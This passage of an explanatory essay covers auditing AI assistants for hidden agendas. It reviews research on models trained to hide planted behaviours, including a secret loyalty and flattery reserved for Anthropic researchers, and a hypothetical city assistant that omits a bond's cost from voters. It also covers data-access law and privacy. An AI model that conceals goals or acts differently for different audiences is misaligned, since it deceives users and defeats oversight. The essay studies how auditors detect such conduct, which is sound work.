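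*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI investigator, which succeeded 13% of the time alone and 42% of the time when many copies pooled their findings. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, success depended on tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and a search through its training data. An auditor outside the company normally has neither. The method in *Diff Mining* also uses inside access. It compares a model before and after a round of training, and it turned up words such as "chocolate" that pointed to the planted beliefs.

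One game is a narrow basis for general claims, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct. The researchers varied which tools the investigator had besides ordinary chat.

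| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Making the model continue many prepared openings to its answers | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Making the model complete many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

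The three best tools don't inspect the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than a chat app gives. Tools that inspect or alter the internals helped a little with the easiest models and slightly hurt with those that had the toughest training in concealment. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to make use of what these tools found. It is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use them better. None of the tools searched the training data, which had mattered a lot in the earlier game.

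One of the 14 behaviours depended on the audience: the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no internal tool helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then knew which audiences to compare. With that tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. An auditor who doesn't know which segments a system treats differently could also try having the system write the user's side.

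It also helps to know who might benefit. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box testing of models with a secret loyalty revealed little unless the auditors knew who the beneficiary was.

Access to a model's internals is most useful for showing what causes its behavior. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, including the promotion of an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers located internal features that responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". When they suppressed the features for each planted objective, the share of test answers that expressed it fell from 100% to zero. This is close to proof that the features caused those answers. But unlike an auditor of the stadium assistant, the researchers had planted the objectives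 and knew where to look.

The auditor can run a simpler version of the same experiment on the operator's instructions by removing the line "Show each resident what the stadium would do for them" and asking the questions again. If the cost reappears in the answers, the line caused the omission. To learn why an official wrote the line, the auditor needs other evidence, such as drafts, emails and the official's reaction to the first complaint. An email that rejects a version mentioning the cost because "it will lose us votes" would be better evidence of motive than any number of the AI's answers.

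### Acting on effects without proving a goal

Few auditors will see such an email, and some legal scholars think regulators shouldn't need one. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs lack intentions as humans have them, so rules that require intent could leave the companies behind them free of liability. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and deploy it to a standard of reasonable care. On this view, a city whose assistant hides the cost of a bond from every voter has a problem to fix even if no one intended to hide it.

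Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without this requirement, fear of lawsuits would keep people from saying true and useful things. That fear doesn't deter software, so they see no reason to extend the protection to it.

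European law has moved some way in this direction. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the same clause still refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

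The main reply is that effects are harder to establish than they sound. Auditors can measure a tilt in the answers fairly well, but a change in what people believe or how they vote is much harder to detect, as Eady and colleagues' study of Russian tweets showed. A regulator who had to prove an effect on voters might win fewer cases than one who had to prove a goal. A regulator who acted on the tilt alone might also penalize honest advice about a good bond, because that advice tilts too.

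The point about fear is also weaker than it looks, because penalties can intimidate a chatbot's provider even though they can't intimidate the chatbot. A provider that faces penalties for any tilt can easily avoid them by making the chatbot refuse to discuss bonds at all. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care weakens this objection, since a provider that tests for tilts and corrects them would have little to fear.

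The two sides are closer than they seem, because courts routinely infer intent from conduct and circumstances. Gervais and Nay point this out, and note that courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. The tests on the stadium bond produce this kind of circumstantial evidence. How much of it a regulator needs should depend on what the regulator plans to do. To make the assistant state the cost in every answer, the regulator only needs to show that the omission is real and matters to voters. To accuse the construction firm or a city official of arranging the omission, it also has to show that the tilt matches their interests, and preferably how the tilt got into the answers.

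## Who can see the messages sent to several audiences

Nearly all of this evidence depends on somebody seeing what the system told more than one audience. The residents could do some of this checking themselves by publishing and comparing the answers they received. Economists have studied whether such openness makes a speaker more honest.

### Speaking in private and in public

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows something that two audiences don't. The speaker's claims are *cheap talk*: the speaker can make them without direct penalty, and nobody can verify them. Each audience acts on its beliefs, and the speaker cares what both do.

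Suppose the stadium's owner knows whether it will make a profit. The owner wants investors to think it will, so that they put money in, and wants the city council to think it won't, so that the council pays a subsidy. The table shows how much the owner gains, in millions of dollars, when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. (The numbers are invented.)

| What is true | Investors | Council | Both together |
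|---|---|---|---|
| The stadium will make a profit | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The stadium will lose money | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In a private meeting with investors, the owner will always predict a profit, because admitting a loss would cost $1 million. Investors who understand this will ignore the prediction. For the same reason, the council will ignore the owner's predictions of a loss. But if the owner must make one statement to both audiences, any lie gains $1 million from one of them and loses $3 million from the other, so the owner tells the truth and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, and suggest that it may apply to a politician with liberal and conservative constituents.

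In general, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the two numbers in the investors' column and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the two in the council's. The owner can be honest with investors in private only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both at least zero, and in public only if *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ are both at least zero. So a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public, but the reverse isn't true.

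An extra listener can also make an honest speaker dishonest. Suppose the owner gains $1 million by telling a business partner the truth, whether it is a profit or a loss, but admitting a profit to the council would now cost $3 million in lost subsidy. Alone with the partner, the owner is honest. With the council listening, admitting a profit costs $2 million overall, so the owner predicts a loss either way and the partner learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*. For example, a letter of recommendation may be less honest if its subject will read it.

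Letting audiences compare the messages they receive makes private messages more like a public statement. That should work well against a campaign that tells supporters and opponents contradictory things. It would do little about the three stadium answers, because mentioning the cost would lose votes among retirees, parents and shop owners alike, so mentioning it publicly would lose votes too. Residents who compared their answers would find that all three omit the cost.

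An auditor who reads the messages in confidence can discourage lying without adding a listener to the conversation. Farrell and Gibbons's model has no penalties, but they are easy to add. If a lie gains the owner $1 million and the fine for it is $20 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 5%.

The model differs from the stadium case in two ways. Audiences in the model know what the speaker wants, while people who use an assistant with a hidden agenda don't, and may believe claims they would ignore if they knew about it. Claims in the model also can't be verified, whereas anyone can look up the terms of a loan. Koessler (2008) finds in *Lobbying with two audiences* that when speakers can prove what they say, mutual discipline disappears, and some speakers will reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. So the theory doesn't support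 publishing every message as a general rule.

### Records that users donate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can donate that copy to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 80 ChatGPT users, which contained 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had written to its memory. An auditor who simulates users usually has to guess what such entries contain.

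Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of 2,050 memory entries without the user asking it to remember anything. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar figure, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates. About half of the 2,050 entries contained psychological information, such as a user's goals or fears.

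Donated records show what real people received, but not everything that shaped it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used companion chatbot transcripts that did not include the settings chosen by users or platforms. Records like these would not include an operator's instruction to promote something.

Donors also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their chats were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. Only two of the 80 people in Dash and colleagues' study were 65 or older, too few to audit the messages retirees receive.

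A bigger difficulty is that donated histories contain only the questions donors chose to ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the histories of 300 users. If one user in 500 asks about a particular bond, a collection of that size will probably include no one who did. It is more efficient to have volunteers send set questions from their own accounts, as the Princeton researchers did through a browser extension.

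### The experiment on X's feed

To learn whether a tilt changes anybody's mind, researchers need to vary what people see, because records alone can't show this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did so without X's cooperation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on one feed setting for about seven weeks. They randomly assigned half to the algorithmic feed and half to the chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Several hundred also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person.

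The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups of users. For Democrats, the share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, an increase of 3.9 percentage points. For Republicans and independents, it was 52.4% and 54.2%, an increase of 1.8 points. If the groups count equally, the shared tilt is about 2.9 points relative to the chronological feed. The algorithm also accommodated its users by giving each group a larger boost of political activists from its own side.

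Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change.

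Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one ended up with almost the same views as those who stayed (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and this is a likely reason, because users still see posts from accounts they follow after they turn the algorithm off.

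This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two results come from different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

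The same explanation might account for an earlier result from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Related studies of Meta's platforms also found no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the feed experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, after it could already have influenced whom people followed. This explanation fits the results on X, but it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm ever changed anyone's views. The platforms also differ in their content and in what their owners want. For auditors, turning a system off is a poor way to test whether it has influenced people.

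Working without X limited the study. The researchers mostly had to trust participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. The sample was also too small to test reliably whether the effect differed between groups, although it seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. If so, the tilt reached both audiences but persuaded only one. None of this shows that X intended the result. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a system built only to hold attention might have produced the same tilt.

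### Advertising archives

An advertising archive lists a sponsor's ads regardless of which audience saw them, so it is fairly easy to compare what different audiences were shown. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish an archive that identifies who paid for each ad and the main criteria used to target it. Companies have resisted this requirement. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that Amazon won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order.

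Ad archives cover only paid messages, but most of the Internet Research Agency's material was unpaid posts. The archives also depend on the names that buyers give, so someone who bought ads through a Texan patriots' page and a Black community page might appear as two unrelated sponsors.

Since October 2025, another EU regulation has required political ads to name their sponsor on a label and disclose how the sponsor targeted them. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Campaigns must now reach those companies' users there through other content, including ordinary posts that no advertising archive records. The rules may have made some political messages harder to compare, at least on those companies' platforms.

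### Provider logs

A provider's logs contain the actual answers that every segment received, but also people's medical worries and family quarrels. Researchers can avoid publishing the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories, removes names and contact details on the donor's own device and releases labels for each conversation, such as its topic, without the text. A provider could similarly use software to label whether each answer about the bond mentions the cost.

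It could then publish only totals, with a little random noise added to each. The noise can provide *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. A setting called ε controls the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, including one person changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%. For a count to which each person contributes once, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at this setting.

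Suppose 5,000 retirees ask about the bond and 200 of the answers (4%) mention the cost. Noise of 14 answers would typically leave that figure between 3.7% and 4.3%. If other assistants mention the cost 85% of the time, the auditor can still see the difference clearly.

Retirees are harder to identify. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed explicit statements about who the users were from the messages of 1,057 ChatGPT users, then had a language model infer each user's age group. The model did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or above. A provider would have the unedited messages and might do much better, but an audit that sorts users by a model's guesses could easily include no retirees.

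Logs, like donated records, can't replace matched tests. If the provider alone decides what to count, outsiders have to take its word for the result. An auditor could instead write the labelling rules and choose the facts to look for, while the provider runs the analysis under supervision.

### Registers of operator goals

Even complete logs of answers may not reveal what an operator asked for. Jiang and colleagues' detectors could not trace a push to the operator when the operator had instructed the model to hide its goal behind plain facts. A register could fill this gap if operators filed their standing instructions, the outcome they want from the assistant and who benefits, and updated the entry whenever the instructions changed. Metaxa and Engler (2026) observe in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that AI companies are currently inconsistent about disclosing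 such changes.

The EU's AI Act provides for a somewhat similar public database of high-risk AI systems, with a description of each one's intended purpose. High-risk systems include those intended to influence elections or how people vote. But providers write the descriptions themselves, and the city would presumably describe its assistant as a source of information for residents.

Any register would have the same problem. The instruction "Show each resident what the stadium would do for them" looks harmless, and the register would omit an official's unwritten wishes and any bias the model had picked up in training. A register would be most useful for catching people who had filed a false statement, since a false filing is easier to prove than a motive.

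Operators who don't want competitors to read their instructions could publish a *cryptographic hash* of them, a short code that changes if even one character of the instructions is altered. An auditor who later received the instructions in confidence could check that they matched the code. A match would prove that the operator had written the instructions by the time it published the code, but not that the assistant had used them.

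### What European law opens

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) lets them request public data, and Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data too. The Weizenbaum Institute gives personalized recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of non-public data, and a cross-audience audit needs both. According to the European Commission, applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data and commit to publishing their results.

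Vetted access has been available since 29 October 2025 (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026), but it has started slowly. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The law also doesn't define "data", and Annabell argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) that platforms use this omission to narrow the term to aggregated, predefined datasets. Data averaged over all users would be of little use to an auditor who wants to know what each segment saw.

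Article 37 requires the same companies to undergo independent audits, which they pay for. Auditors can be strict. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for not checking every user's age and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But audits depend heavily on which risks the company describes. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok may have generated without people's consent, yet its risk report treats such images mostly as content made elsewhere. A company could likewise assess the risk of foreign propaganda in great detail and never consider whether its own system favours one side.

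These rules will soon apply to ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers, because the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many answers involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but they consider the question open. They also expect that OpenAI will have to publish an archive of its ads.

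Researchers will probably learn little about ChatGPT from the right to public data, because conversations are private unless users share them. They could learn much more through vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews divert readers from news sites.

None of this would apply to the stadium assistant, even in a European city. The strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the city's assistant would be a separate service from ChatGPT even if it used an OpenAI model. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques also applies to small systems, but it gives researchers no right to data. Residents would still have a GDPR right to copies of their own conversations, and could pool them.

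### The United States

No US federal law gives researchers access comparable to what Article 40 provides. An executive order from July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, and lets vendors meet part of that standard by disclosing the models' standing instructions. The order applies to government purchasing and does not address disclosure to the public.

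Elsewhere, researchers depend largely on simulated users, volunteers and access that companies grant voluntarily and can withdraw. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the case for access

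The privacy objection is strong, and removing names doesn't resolve it. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. With explicit self-descriptions removed, the model that had failed to recognize older users still inferred country and gender well, scoring 0.86 and 0.76 on a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. But it misclassified half of the women as men and often misclassified Pakistani users as American or British. A provider that released supposedly anonymous logs would expose some users and could harm others by leading readers to false conclusions about them.

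This is a good reason not to publish conversations, but a weaker reason to refuse supervised access to totals. It is hardly a reason to refuse the use of test accounts, which contain no real person's secrets. An auditor can start with test accounts and ask for data from real users only if the tests find something. In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* similarly tells researchers to consider whether public data would be enough before they apply for more.

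Companies also have legitimate secrets. An operator's instructions might include the largest discount a chatbot may offer, and a full description of a ranking system could help spammers exploit it. The DSA lets a platform ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, if the platform suggests another way to supply suitable data. That seems a reasonable compromise, because an auditor can read a document without publishing it. A company has a much weaker case for hiding a goal that works only while users don't know about it than for hiding a discount limit.

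The best argument for access is that the evidence disappears. Metaxa and Engler point out that nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question no one asked at the time. Their project asks AI models about hundreds of topics every week. While the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more prompts about abortion, and a week later it was back to normal. Weekly questions can detect such a change, but they can't explain it or show which users it affected, as the company's records might.

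Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy but destroys evidence for auditors. A provider could reduce this conflict by deleting the text and keeping a short record of each answer about an election or a public vote. For the bond, the record would need the date, the type of question, the segment, whether the answer mentioned the cost, and which version of the instructions applied. If the segments are large, this record identifies nobody, and an auditor could still use it years after the vote.
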